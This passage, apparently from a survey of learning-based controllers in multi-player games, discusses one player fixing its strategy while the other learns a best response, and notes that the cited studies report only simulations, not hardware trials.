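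A player who stops learning but keeps its strategy is less of a threat to convergence, because the other player then faces an ordinary one-player problem, for which policy iteration converges. The outcome need not be an equilibrium, and the player who does not adapt may benefit from the other learning its best response. If player 2 commits to doing nothing, player 1 learns a gain of 10.83 and has a cost of 10.83, while player 2 has a cost of 0.77, compared with 1 in its best equilibrium.

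None of these game studies tests its controllers on hardware. An and colleagues name real-world applications as future work, and Jing, Wu, Handwerker and their respective colleagues report only numerical experiments. A physical trial would combine noisy sensors, limits on how hard the machine can be probed without damage, changing parameters, and controllers that may fail while the others are still learning. The simulations examine these difficulties separately or leave them out.
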